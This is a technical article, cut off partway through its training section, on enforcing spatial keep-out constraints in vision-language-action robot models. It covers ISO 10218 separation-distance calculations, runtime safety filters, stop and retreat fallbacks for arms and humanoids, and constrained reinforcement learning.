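# Spatial keep-out constraints in robot foundation models: how to train, enforce and verify them

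## What a keep-out constraint is and where it can be enforced

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. Developers train it on recordings from many robots and many tasks, hoping it will also handle tasks and rooms that are not in the recordings. A keep-out constraint is a rule that forbids any part of the robot from coming within a given distance of a person or object, or allows it only below a set speed. The space the rule restricts is called the keep-out region.

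Factories have applied rules of this kind to industrial robots for decades, mostly with fences and light curtains, but a fence doesn't work when a person and a robot share a table. For example, a robot arm might sort coloured blocks into trays while a person sits opposite and occasionally reaches across for a cup. If the arm must stay at least 50 cm from the person's hand, some part of the system has to enforce this at every moment, including when the hand comes out from behind a box, right beside the next block.

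A keep-out rule can be geometric, such as "stay 50 cm from the hand", or semantic, such as "do not carry a knife towards a face", which depends on what the robot holds and what is in front of it. A robot can keep every required distance and still do harm. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) gives the example of an arm that carries a cup of water above a laptop without touching anything, where a spill would ruin the laptop. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher but drags it off the table by moving the lamp. Geometric protection does little in such cases. In one scene of *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), with a cup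 of water in the gripper, the violation rate was 70% with no filter, 65% with a purely geometric filter, and zero with a filter that also encoded the semantic rules.

Keep-out constraints are the narrower, geometric problem. An engineer can write the rule as an inequality on distance and check it, which is a large advantage.

### Hard and soft limits

Let d be the shortest distance between any part of the arm and the hand, and let h = d − 50 cm. The robot obeys the rule when h ≥ 0. The designer separately chooses how strictly the robot must obey, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels. A hard constraint requires h ≥ 0 at every time step. A probabilistic constraint requires it with at least a stated probability. With a soft constraint, the designer only encourages the robot to obey, by adding a penalty for violations to its objective or capping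 their expected total over a whole run.

The weaker levels can sound stricter than they are. A robot that takes 50 steps a second and satisfies the rule with probability 0.99 at each step may still break it once every two seconds on average. A cap on the expected number of violating steps doesn't account for how severe each violation is, so a step at 49 cm counts the same as one at 2 cm. But hard constraints require accurate models, an optimisation problem that has a solution, and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025).

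To meet a hard constraint, a robot must be able to keep h ≥ 0 in the future as well as now. Suppose an arm is 55 cm from a resting hand, moving towards it at 1 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m, so even if it brakes immediately, it stops 45 cm from the hand. At 55 cm the arm still satisfied the 50 cm limit but could no longer avoid breaching it. Control engineers therefore try to keep the robot within the safe set, the states from which it can keep satisfying the constraint. People also move, and no robot can guarantee 50 cm of clearance from someone who lunges at it, so any hard limit around a person depends on an assumption about how fast that person can approach.

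### From images to motion

The main kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts each camera image into numerical features. A large language model, called the language backbone, combines those features with the instruction ("put the red blocks in the left tray") and usually with the robot's joint positions. An action decoder converts the result into commands, such as target joint angles or small displacements of the gripper. Roboticists call the whole learned function the policy, a term they also use for other kinds of learned controllers. The nominal action is the action the policy proposes, before any safety mechanism changes it.

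Most current VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one call. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model of about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence that takes up to four camera views and returns 50 steps at a time. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so the arm acts for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on images taken before the chunk began. Li and colleagues call this a visual "blind spot". A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 30 to 50 cm in that time, and 50 cm is the whole margin in the block-sorting scene. The only layer below the model is a simple controller that drives each joint towards its commanded position.

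Many decoders generate the chunk by diffusion or flow matching, and both start from random noise and refine it. In diffusion, as Son, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, set it out, training adds noise to a demonstrated action sequence and teaches the network to predict that noise. At run time the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each pass, guided by the current images, until a usable sequence remains. Flow matching draws a straight line from a noise sample ε to a demonstrated chunk A:

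A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The network learns the velocity along that line, A − ε, and at run time follows its predicted velocity in steps from fresh noise to a new chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four steps and π0.7 takes five. Starting from noise is useful because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass a box on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average will steer into the box, whereas a generative decoder can produce a path on one side.

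### Why imitation does not supply the distance

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, often by remote control, and training adjusts the network until the recorded actions become as probable as possible given the images and the instruction. Li and colleagues write the loss that training minimises as

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) ],

where π_θ is the policy with its parameters θ, a_t is the demonstrated action at time t, o_≤t stands for everything observed up to then, and l is the instruction. The sum runs over the steps of a demonstration and E averages over the dataset. Distance to a person appears nowhere in it. The flow-matching version averages squared errors over the dimensions of the action, so an error of two centimetres towards the hand costs as much as an error of two centimetres away from it.

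This matters more because the recordings contain little careful behaviour at the edge of the keep-out region. A competent demonstrator stays well clear of people or works with nobody at the table, so the data hold almost nothing about what to do at 52 cm. Developers who want such examples have to create them. *ESCAPE* (2026), a study of simulated arms among obstacles, sampled gripper positions and discarded those too far from an obstacle to be challenging or too close to be safe. This produced more than 100,000 collision-free trajectories near obstacle boundaries. Even with these, the study also ran the trained policy, collected the states in which it was about to collide, and added corrections for them.

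Recordings of failure can help if the training method treats them as failures. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a method that learned from both collisions and successes cut the collision rate by 5.34% in the hardest simulated scene, compared with cloning successes alone. Simply mixing the two kinds of data gave the worst results. The π0.7 training set includes failed episodes, with labels for speed, overall quality and mistakes such as a missed grasp, but no label for how close the arm came to a person.

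A state is out of distribution when it is unlike the policy's training data. For a policy trained at empty tables, a forearm across the trays is out of distribution. The perception system that feeds a safety filter can have the same problem, for example when a hand detector trained on bare hands is shown a rubber glove. Small errors make the problem worse because each one moves the robot slightly away from the demonstrated path, and the next action starts from there. This is why low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot runs on its own outputs, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

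Measurement is also a problem. Most VLAs work from flat images, and *MOSAIC* (Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2026) notes that this leaves the network to infer depth, the proximity of objects and free space implicitly. Nothing inside the model corresponds to a calibrated reading of "53 cm". The model does contain some spatial information. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses attention heads inside a VLA, components that weight parts of the image, to locate the object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. But the policy only identifies the target, and the distances come from three-dimensional shapes that a separate module fits to the objects.

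A visible danger does not reliably turn the arm away either. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed three VLAs frames from about 1,500 videos of household robots causing harm, with the fixed instruction "complete the household task". The vision and language parts of the networks responded as the harm appeared, though much of that response tracked mere motion in the video. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the first predicted action mostly went towards the danger. The study did not compare these actions with actions on calm frames, so it cannot show whether danger changed the behaviour, but it gives no sign of a built-in reflex to withdraw. High task scores do not rule out unsafe behaviour. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates scenes without people, fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still broke a safety rule in 18 to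 28% of episodes.

### Four places to enforce the limit

If the robot does not learn the keep-out distance from imitation, someone has to add it. They can do so in four places, which differ mainly in how much information each requires.

| Place | Information about the person | Information about the robot and its dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and objective | Examples of people near the arm, real or simulated, with distances if the objective penalises closeness | No explicit model; the network absorbs the dynamics from data |
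| Action generation | Position at the start of the chunk and a forecast for its duration | A model that converts a candidate chunk into arm positions, and access to the decoder |
| Runtime filter | Position at every control step and a limit on approach speed | Joint positions, the shape of every guarded link, the response to commands, braking limits |
| Independent protective stop | Presence inside a zone, from its own sensor | Worst-case stopping time and distance |

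Developers can change the training, with demonstrations that steer round a hand or with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that penalises getting close to one. This adds no computation while the robot runs, but the constraint stays soft, meaning that training discourages violations without ruling them out. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that safety training broadens the range of situations a policy can handle but provides "no hard constraint" outside the training scenarios. Even a very low violation rate in testing doesn't make the constraint hard, because the rate covers only the situations tested.

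Diffusion and flow matching offer a second place to enforce the constraint, since a designer can push the action chunk away from the person at each refinement step. Son and colleagues mention CAPE, which steers the refinement with a collision cost computed from a three-dimensional scan of the obstacles, and SafeDiffuser and SafeFlow, which impose explicit safety conditions on the steps. The task objective can outweigh a collision cost. Explicit conditions are stronger, but they still rely on the scene as observed or forecast when generation began, so they can't account for unexpected movement while the robot executes the chunk.

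A runtime filter sits between the policy and the motors, checks each action before the robot carries it out, and changes unsafe actions as little as it can. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, build one around an unmodified VLA to protect objects, as most published tests on VLAs do. One family of filters uses a control barrier function to measure clearance from the keep-out region, and lets that clearance decrease more slowly as the robot nears the boundary, where it may not decrease at all. Another, the reachability shield, lets the robot move only while it has a stopping motion that the shield has already verified as safe. Because such a filter acts on commands, it can stay in place when the policy is replaced, which is useful now that Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, run a humanoid without a VLA by letting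 a general vision-language model call a library of motor skills.

The filter is the natural place to enforce a hard constraint, but it is also the most demanding of the four. If its model has the wrong hand position or omits a forearm, the guarantee does not apply to the real scene. The filter also needs a fallback for when no action that serves the task is safe. *Your Model Already Knows* specifies an emergency stop. Agarwal and Raghunathan's implementation executes the policy's original action and logs the event. This removes the filter's protection at those moments, so the two researchers treat the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

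An independent protective stop, the crudest option, uses a separate sensor and controller to halt the arm when anything enters a zone. It needs no information about the task and works whatever the policy outputs. Because it does not share the policy's cameras, one blocked lens cannot disable both. Tsai and colleagues state two conditions for any safeguard. Task components must have no way to bypass it, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to act safely when the safeguard intervenes. A simple stop meets the first condition more easily than anything built into a neural network, but it can fail the second because halting can cause harm when the robot is holding a load over somebody's lap. Frequent halts also make the robot useless for the job.

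The 2025 review of barrier functions recommends combining hard filters during execution with soft shaping during training, which seems right for robots near people. The filter enforces the constraint, and training reduces how often the filter has to act. The protective stop is the backup when they fail.

This division of labour largely fixes the order of the work. The distance comes first, with its assumptions about human speed and robot braking, because every later component takes it as an input. Training comes next, then the filter. Locating people comes after the filter, even though the camera runs first in the finished machine, because the filter's design determines what perception must deliver, how accurately and how often. Testing has to cover the assembled system and include people, clothing and movements unlike the training data, since Tsai and colleagues are surely right that a safety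 requirement should still apply in unfamiliar situations. Safety claims come last, and they can cover only what the assumptions and tests support.

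## Specifying the protected distance and the safe stop

The 50 cm in the block-sorting example was arbitrary. In practice, engineers calculate the distance from how fast a person can approach and how long the robot takes to stop, which they can do before anyone trains a policy. Most of the rules they follow come from ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition of its second part (ISO, 2025) includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with workers.

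### Two ways to share a workspace

In the standard's speed and separation monitoring mode, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can meet. The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which a moving robot can still stop in time. A person may still walk into the stationary arm, but a moving arm never touches anyone. The other relevant mode, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury thresholds. IBF Solutions lists a third type, hand-guided control, in which the operator leads the arm by hand, so a keep-out distance does not apply.

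The contact thresholds differ for transient contact, where the struck body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact, where the arm pins the body part against something. ISO gives these thresholds in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but covers the separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow.

Power and force limiting is poorly suited to robot foundation models because the harm from a contact depends on what the robot is holding. For this sort of reason, the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the workpieces and the task program. A VLA can change both whenever someone gives it a new instruction. If a team has validated the contact forces for plastic blocks, its results don't cover the scissors a user asks for later. A held object also changes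 the separation distance by lengthening the arm, but software can recalculate that distance while the robot runs. Force limits are still worth having as a second layer, and some systems with learned policies also cap the arm's energy.

The standard covers only workplaces where the people present are working adults, a narrower scope than most VLA developers are aiming for. It excludes consumer products, places open to the public, and hazards from mounting an arm on a mobile platform. A team building a household robot can use the calculation, but it can't claim conformity on that basis.

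### The separation distance, term by term

Suppose a sensor detects a person walking straight towards a moving arm. For a short reaction time t_r, nothing changes: the sensor processes its reading, the safety controller decides, and the brakes engage. Meanwhile the robot continues at its speed v and covers v × t_r. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels another v²/2a. The person keeps walking at speed v_h through both phases and covers v_h × (t_r + v/a). Engineers add a margin C for error, and the total is the separation distance S:

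S = v_h (t_r + v/a) + v t_r + v²/(2a) + C

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) use this form of the formula in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. Their margin C covers the scanner's measurement error and the part of a body that can enter the monitored field before the scanner detects it.

For a worked example, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, supply realistic values from experiments with a UR10e, a common industrial arm. They assume a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m. If the arm moves at 1 m/s, it needs 0.4 s to brake, and the terms come to:

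| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human approach during reaction and braking | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 m |
| Robot travel during the reaction time | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| Robot travel while braking | 1² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| Margin for sensing error | | 0.25 m |
| Separation distance | | 1.48 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the separation distance, so stronger brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to walk. Braking at 5 m/s² shortens the robot's braking distance by only 10 cm, but it shortens the whole separation distance by 42 cm, to 1.06 m.

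When the arm has stopped, only what is left of the margin separates the two. If the rule requires an actual gap of 50 cm until the arm is still, as in the block-sorting scene, the designer has to add those 50 cm and have the arm start braking at 1.98 m.

Each input must hold in the worst case, and some are easy to get wrong. The speed v should be the highest the robot can have when the brakes engage, because a learned policy may be accelerating when the person appears. If the arm in the example speeds up at 2.5 m/s² throughout the reaction time, it starts to brake from 1.375 m/s and needs 1.93 m. A speed limit enforced in a control layer below the policy removes this problem. The deceleration must also be achievable with the heaviest load and in the most outstretched pose, since a loaded arm may brake more slowly than an empty one.

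The human speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards around machines. ISO (2024) describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but they cover only walking and arm movements. The standard excludes running, jumping, falling and anyone under 14. A child running at 3 m/s towards the arm in the example would need a distance of 2.25 m. Hands can also move faster than 1.6 m/s. The general formula in ISO 13855, as Drives and Controls gives it, is S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where K is the approach speed, T the overall response time, D_DS the distance a body part can reach past the safeguard before it triggers, and Z a supplement. One of the values it gives for K is 2,000 mm/s, which would increase the example distance to 1.70 m.

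Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* that the distances in ISO 10218-2 are lower bounds, so the engineer has to increase the calculated distance to suit the perception system and the risk analysis of each case. A margin of 25 cm may be more than enough for a laser scanner but too small for a camera that loses track of a hand behind a box.

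### Why the policy should not sit in the stopping loop

Suppose the robot relies on its VLA to detect the person and stop, and one call to the VLA takes 177 ms. The reaction time rises from 0.15 s to 0.327 s. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so they close another 46 cm during the extra time. This increases the separation distance to about 1.94 m.

Even that is optimistic, because it assumes a new call begins the moment the person appears. If the person appears just after the camera has taken the images for one of π0.7's action chunks, the policy can't respond until it has images for the next chunk, 0.3 to 0.5 s later, and the distance grows to between 2.7 and 3.2 m. Tsai and colleagues point out more generally that safety depends on the full delay from a change in the scene to a change in the robot's motion, including actions the robot has already committed to. A high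 command rate alone doesn't shorten that delay much. For example, a filter that runs every 2 ms gains little from its speed if its camera delivers a new frame every 33 ms.

The formula also needs an upper limit on the reaction time rather than an average. A neural network on a shared computer may occasionally take twice as long as usual, and nothing guarantees that it will respond to the person at all. Stopping the robot should therefore not depend on the policy. A separate, faster path should run from a sensor through a simple controller to the brakes, with a response time that engineers can measure and bound.

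Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed the robot may have at a distance d:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a t_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a t_r − v_h

With the values from the example, rounded down:

| Distance to the person | Permitted speed, separate stopping path (0.15 s) | Permitted speed, VLA in the stopping path (0.327 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
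| 0.60 m | 0.13 m/s | 0 |
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0 |

The arm must be stationary by 0.49 m because the person can cover 0.24 m before the arm reacts, and the margin adds 0.25 m. With the VLA in the path, this distance increases to 0.77 m.

With these figures, the block-sorting robot's arm may move at only about 1 cm/s when it is 50 cm from the hand, which is too slow to be useful for sorting. A designer who wants the robot and the person to work at one table has to improve the inputs to the distance calculation, and a better policy does not change any of them. Slow arms and fast, accurate sensing make close work possible. For example, an arm capped at 0.25 m/s that reacts in 50 ms, brakes at 5 m/s² and knows the hand's position to within 10 cm needs a protected distance of only 28 cm.

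A learned model can still reduce how often the robot has to slow down. Faroni and colleagues trained a network to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm during each available action, given the person's position and activity. The robot then chose the action with the smallest predicted slowdown, which cut cycle times in a pick-and-pack task. The network could not override the safety system, so a bad prediction could only make the task take longer.

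### Choosing the keep-out region

The simplest region is a fixed zone on the floor around the robot. In the factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows in proportion to distance when someone enters the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. Engineers can test a fixed zone once, at installation, and an assessor can understand it.

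Fixed zones waste space and time. With a large field the robot can move fast, but it has to stop and restart whenever someone walks past. A small field avoids those stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where operators walked over several shifts, replayed those paths against each field the formula permits, and chose the one that lost the least working time. In one cell this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average across two cells. The recordings can't justify a field smaller than the formula allows, since people may still enter an area they rarely use. Despite the productivity gain, the researchers found no other companies willing to take part, and the two that did were reluctant to reopen a safety design that had already passed its acceptance test.

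A zone that follows the person lets the robot keep working at speed on the far side of the table. The system measures the distance from points on the arm to points on the body and applies the limit to each pair. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 body points with a stereo camera and used a radar sensor to double-check the operator's position. A moving zone demands more of perception than a fixed zone, which only requires the sensor to detect that somebody is there. If the tracker loses a hand, the zone attached to that hand disappears.

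The size of the zone can also depend on speed. At 0.25 m/s the arm in the example needs about 0.70 m, less than half the 1.48 m it needs at 1 m/s. Applying the 1.48 m limit at every speed would forbid many slow movements that are safe. When the zone depends on speed, the keep-out region is a set of combinations of position and speed, which a control barrier function can enforce directly.

Even a zone that follows the person and shrinks at lower speeds can slow the robot considerably. Parma and colleagues tested the standard speed limit in a 15,000-second simulation using recorded movements of a real person. The arm averaged 15% of its normal rate and completed 41 laps of its task. One of their barrier-based controllers completed 994, though it strayed further from its planned path. Much of the difference arises because the standard limit assumes the person approaches at a fixed speed, whereas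 their method predicts the closest approach from tracked motion, including acceleration.

Such predictions save time, but they can weaken the guarantee. If a hand is resting on the table and the system uses its measured speed of zero, the required distance in the example falls to 0.60 m. If the hand then suddenly reaches out at 1.6 m/s, it can cover 88 cm before the arm stops. Parma and colleagues rely on the margin to absorb unmodelled changes in human motion, and on updating the prediction 500 times a second. Fast updates help, but a 25 cm margin cannot absorb an 88 cm reach. A designer who replaces the worst-case speed with a measured one should state how quickly a person may accelerate and calculate the distance from that.

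The robot's own shape also changes when it picks something up. An arm holding a 30 cm ruler reaches up to 30 cm farther, so a filter that still measures from the gripper will overestimate the clearance. The object's orientation matters too, since the ruler may point at the person or along the table.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, studied a hazard that depends entirely on the carried object. A piece of metal can short-circuit a charged battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but it is harmless near only one. In their simulation, which protected batteries and involved no people, a VLA carried groceries that stood in for conductive objects. One carton extended 18 mm from its centre towards each terminal when edge-on, and 34 mm along its diagonal. The same gripper position could therefore be safe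 at one angle and dangerous at another. A fixed zone in the workspace cannot express this rule exactly, because the forbidden positions change as the object turns.

The choice of rule mattered little once each rule had a suitable margin. The researchers compared a filter that blocked simultaneous closeness to both terminals with a simpler one that kept the object away from each terminal separately. With the same 5 mm margin, hazards occurred in 31% of episodes under the first rule and 8% under the second. With a suitable margin for each, both rules brought the hazard rate down to 1.6%, with almost the same task success. On these routes, an object that approached both terminals always approached one of them first, so the simpler filter caught it in time. Both filters, however, needed to measure clearance from the surface of the carried object. With a typical error of 10 mm in the object's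 size, the simpler rule let through hazards in 12% of episodes, compared with only 9.4% for a typical error of 20 mm in the terminals' positions. Underestimating the object's size reduces every real clearance at once, whereas independent position errors partly cancel out.

For a robot near people, this suggests starting with a simple region that follows the person and depends on speed, and focusing on the margin and the shape of whatever the gripper holds. More elaborate rules are worthwhile where the simple region blocks safe work.

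### What the robot should do instead

A keep-out rule is incomplete until it specifies a fallback. The usual fallback is to stop, and machine-safety standards distinguish three ways to do it. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the brakes alone bring the machine to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while they slow the machine under control, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on, so the motors continue to hold its position. The braking rate a in the formula has to be the rate that the chosen stop achieves.

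The designer also has to decide whether to stop the arm where it is or to move it away. Cao and colleagues compared four fallbacks in the battery simulation. Holding removed the commanded movement. Retreat moved the object away from the terminals. The other two, barrier projection and sampled search, tried to find a safe action close to the one the policy wanted. For the rule that considered both terminals together, over 192 episodes each, the results were:

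| Fallback | Task success | Episodes with a hazard | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding reduced the number of completed tasks by two thirds and was no safer than retreat. The high intervention rate suggests that this happens because the arm stays beside the boundary, so the policy receives almost the same observation and outputs the same blocked movement again. The two fallbacks that changed the policy's action as little as possible instead allowed too much movement, letting the object continue along the edge of the danger zone. With a second policy carrying a bowl, retreat again reduced the hazard rate, while the other fallbacks tested left it unchanged.

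This is good evidence that the fallback deserves as much attention as the region. Unlike a battery terminal, however, a person may follow the robot as it retreats, or a second person may be standing behind it. Parma and colleagues warn that an arm that leaves its planned path can hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. Their controller therefore limits how far the arm may deviate, and brakes as hard as the motors allow when it finds no safe action. For a fixed arm near people, a sensible order is to retreat slowly along a path the system has already checked, and to stop if no such path exists. A retreat must satisfy the separation formula for everyone nearby, including anyone the robot is backing towards.

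Stopping can also injure people, for example by spilling a hot drink on them. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller took the movement of the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 s and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 22 cm in the extra 0.14 s. The gentle stop must therefore begin earlier, so a robot carrying a drink needs a larger separation distance than the same robot with an empty gripper. The designer must also decide in advance whether a spill or a collision is worse, in case someone appears too close for a gentle stop. A collision is worse than spilling lukewarm water, but spilling a pan of hot oil might be worse than a slow bump from a padded arm.

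Stopping may also be the wrong response when the arm has pinned someone's hand against the table, because the brakes lock and keep the hand there, possibly under full pressure. The safe response is to release the force and back away a little, or to let a colleague push the arm clear. ISO 10218-2 has a section on preventing trapping, and it requires the instruction handbook to cover moving the robot without drive power. A designer can reduce the risk beforehand by keeping the arm away from places where it could press a hand against a hard surface.

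The specification should also cover the restart. ISO 13855 requires extra measures against an unexpected restart if a whole person can be inside the guarded space. With a VLA, the rest of an interrupted action chunk is also out of date, because it was computed from observations made before the stop. The controller should discard the remaining actions and request a new chunk from the policy once the region is clear.

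### Robots that fall when they stop

The separation formula assumes that a robot is safe once it stops moving, which is true of an arm bolted to a table. A humanoid on two legs needs power to its motors to stay upright. A category 0 stop cuts that power, so the robot falls, and a robot 1.7 m tall can hit someone about 1.7 m away even if it was standing still. If the stop was triggered because a person came too close, it therefore creates a new hazard for that person.

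Agility Robotics, the American company that makes the humanoid Digit, met this problem in its early commercial robots. Its *Built for the Real World* says that the company added a safety controller outside the robot, and that Digit would fall if it lost communication with that controller. The company later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes as keeping the motors powered while the robot decelerates, then removing power. On a humanoid, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even so, the company kept these robots behind physical barriers.

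Agility's newest model, Digit 5, announced in September 2026, is meant to work without the barriers. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, quotes its three responses to people nearby: avoiding them, stopping, or sitting down. The choice depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. Sitting is a reasonable fallback for a biped because it leaves the body little distance to fall, but it takes time. If sitting down took 2 s, a person could walk 3.2 m before the robot reached its safe posture, so the robot would have to begin while the person was still far away. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) still rates legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels.

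Existing standards don't cover these machines well. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for personal-care robots doesn't address industrial sites. That proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which covers "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. These include wheeled balancing robots and four-legged robots as well as humanoids.

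That standard is still a draft. ISO's stage code listed it as a working draft on 21 June 2025. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened consultation among the committee's members (stage 30.20). It still needs a wider vote and final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Part 1 covers only the robot, and Part 2 will cover integrating it into a workplace. Homes are outside the standard's scope.

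China has moved sooner. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s when a robot approaches people. A speed cap helps and is easy to check, but it doesn't replace a protected distance. With the reaction time, braking and margin from the worked example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s still needs 0.94 m to stop before it meets a walking person, and a biped needs more if it has to sit down first.

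## Training the policy to keep clear

A runtime filter can use the protected distance as soon as an engineer has calculated it, but a policy trained by ordinary imitation doesn't take it into account. Developers can change the training in several ways, such as choosing safer demonstrations or teaching the policy to recognise states it can no longer escape from. The main published tests on VLAs measure whether the robot avoids furniture and boxes, so they are only indirect evidence that it would avoid a person's hand.

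### Imitating collision-free demonstrations

The smallest change is to the training data. A motion planner, a program that searches for a path through a three-dimensional model of the scene, can discard any path that brings any part of the arm too close to its surroundings at any point. For the block-sorting robot, a developer could seat a simulated person at the table, vary where the hand rests, and have the planner produce thousands of sorting movements that stay at least 50 cm from the hand. A policy trained to imitate these movements learns the usual detours around a hand, which it can't learn from recordings made with nobody at the table.

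The planner's guarantee covers only the demonstrations, not the policy that imitates them. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of simulated and real arms working around obstacles, used as one baseline OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, fine-tuned only on demonstrations without collisions. In 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target, this policy completed the task in 52% of episodes but did so without touching the obstacle in only 39% of all episodes, so a quarter of its successes involved touching the obstacle. Including failed attempts, the arm touched the obstacle in 36% of episodes.

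Clean demonstrations never show a collision, so they don't indicate that a collision is worse than a missed grasp. They also contain few recoveries, and collecting corrections like those in *ESCAPE* requires running the policy and letting it reach states that need correction.

Helping the policy find its target doesn't make it safer either. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested SPOC, a model trained by imitation to move a robot through simulated houses. Giving one version the target's true location in the image raised its success at finding objects from 58% to 82%, but also raised its safety violations from 14.6 to 23.5 per episode. In a larger version, the same help more than doubled success and left violations at about 17.5.

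### Rewarding the task within a safety budget

Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. To include safety, developers describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. This has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a cost c_t for each time step and a budget b for the total. In the block-sorting scene, the cost could be 1 for every step the arm spends within 50 cm of the hand and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π that solves

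maximise J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ b.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E averages over episodes, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

The usual training methods can't handle the constraint directly, so developers move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier works as a price. At λ = 2, one violation is worthwhile for the policy if it brings in more than 2 units of reward. Training improves the policy at the current price, measures the average cost, and then adjusts the price with a step size α:

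λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − b)).

The penalty weight on keep-out violations rises while the average violation is above the allowed limit and falls when it is below, so the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed weight.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to SPOC. Their simulated robot moves through houses and picks up objects, and five kinds of event cost 1 each:

- a collision in a confined corner;
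- a collision with something the robot saw earlier but no longer has in view (a "blind spot");
- disturbing an item in a cluster of fragile objects;
- knocking down something precariously balanced, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

None of these involves a person or a distance. All the events are contacts or their consequences, so they don't train the policy to stay 50 cm from anything.

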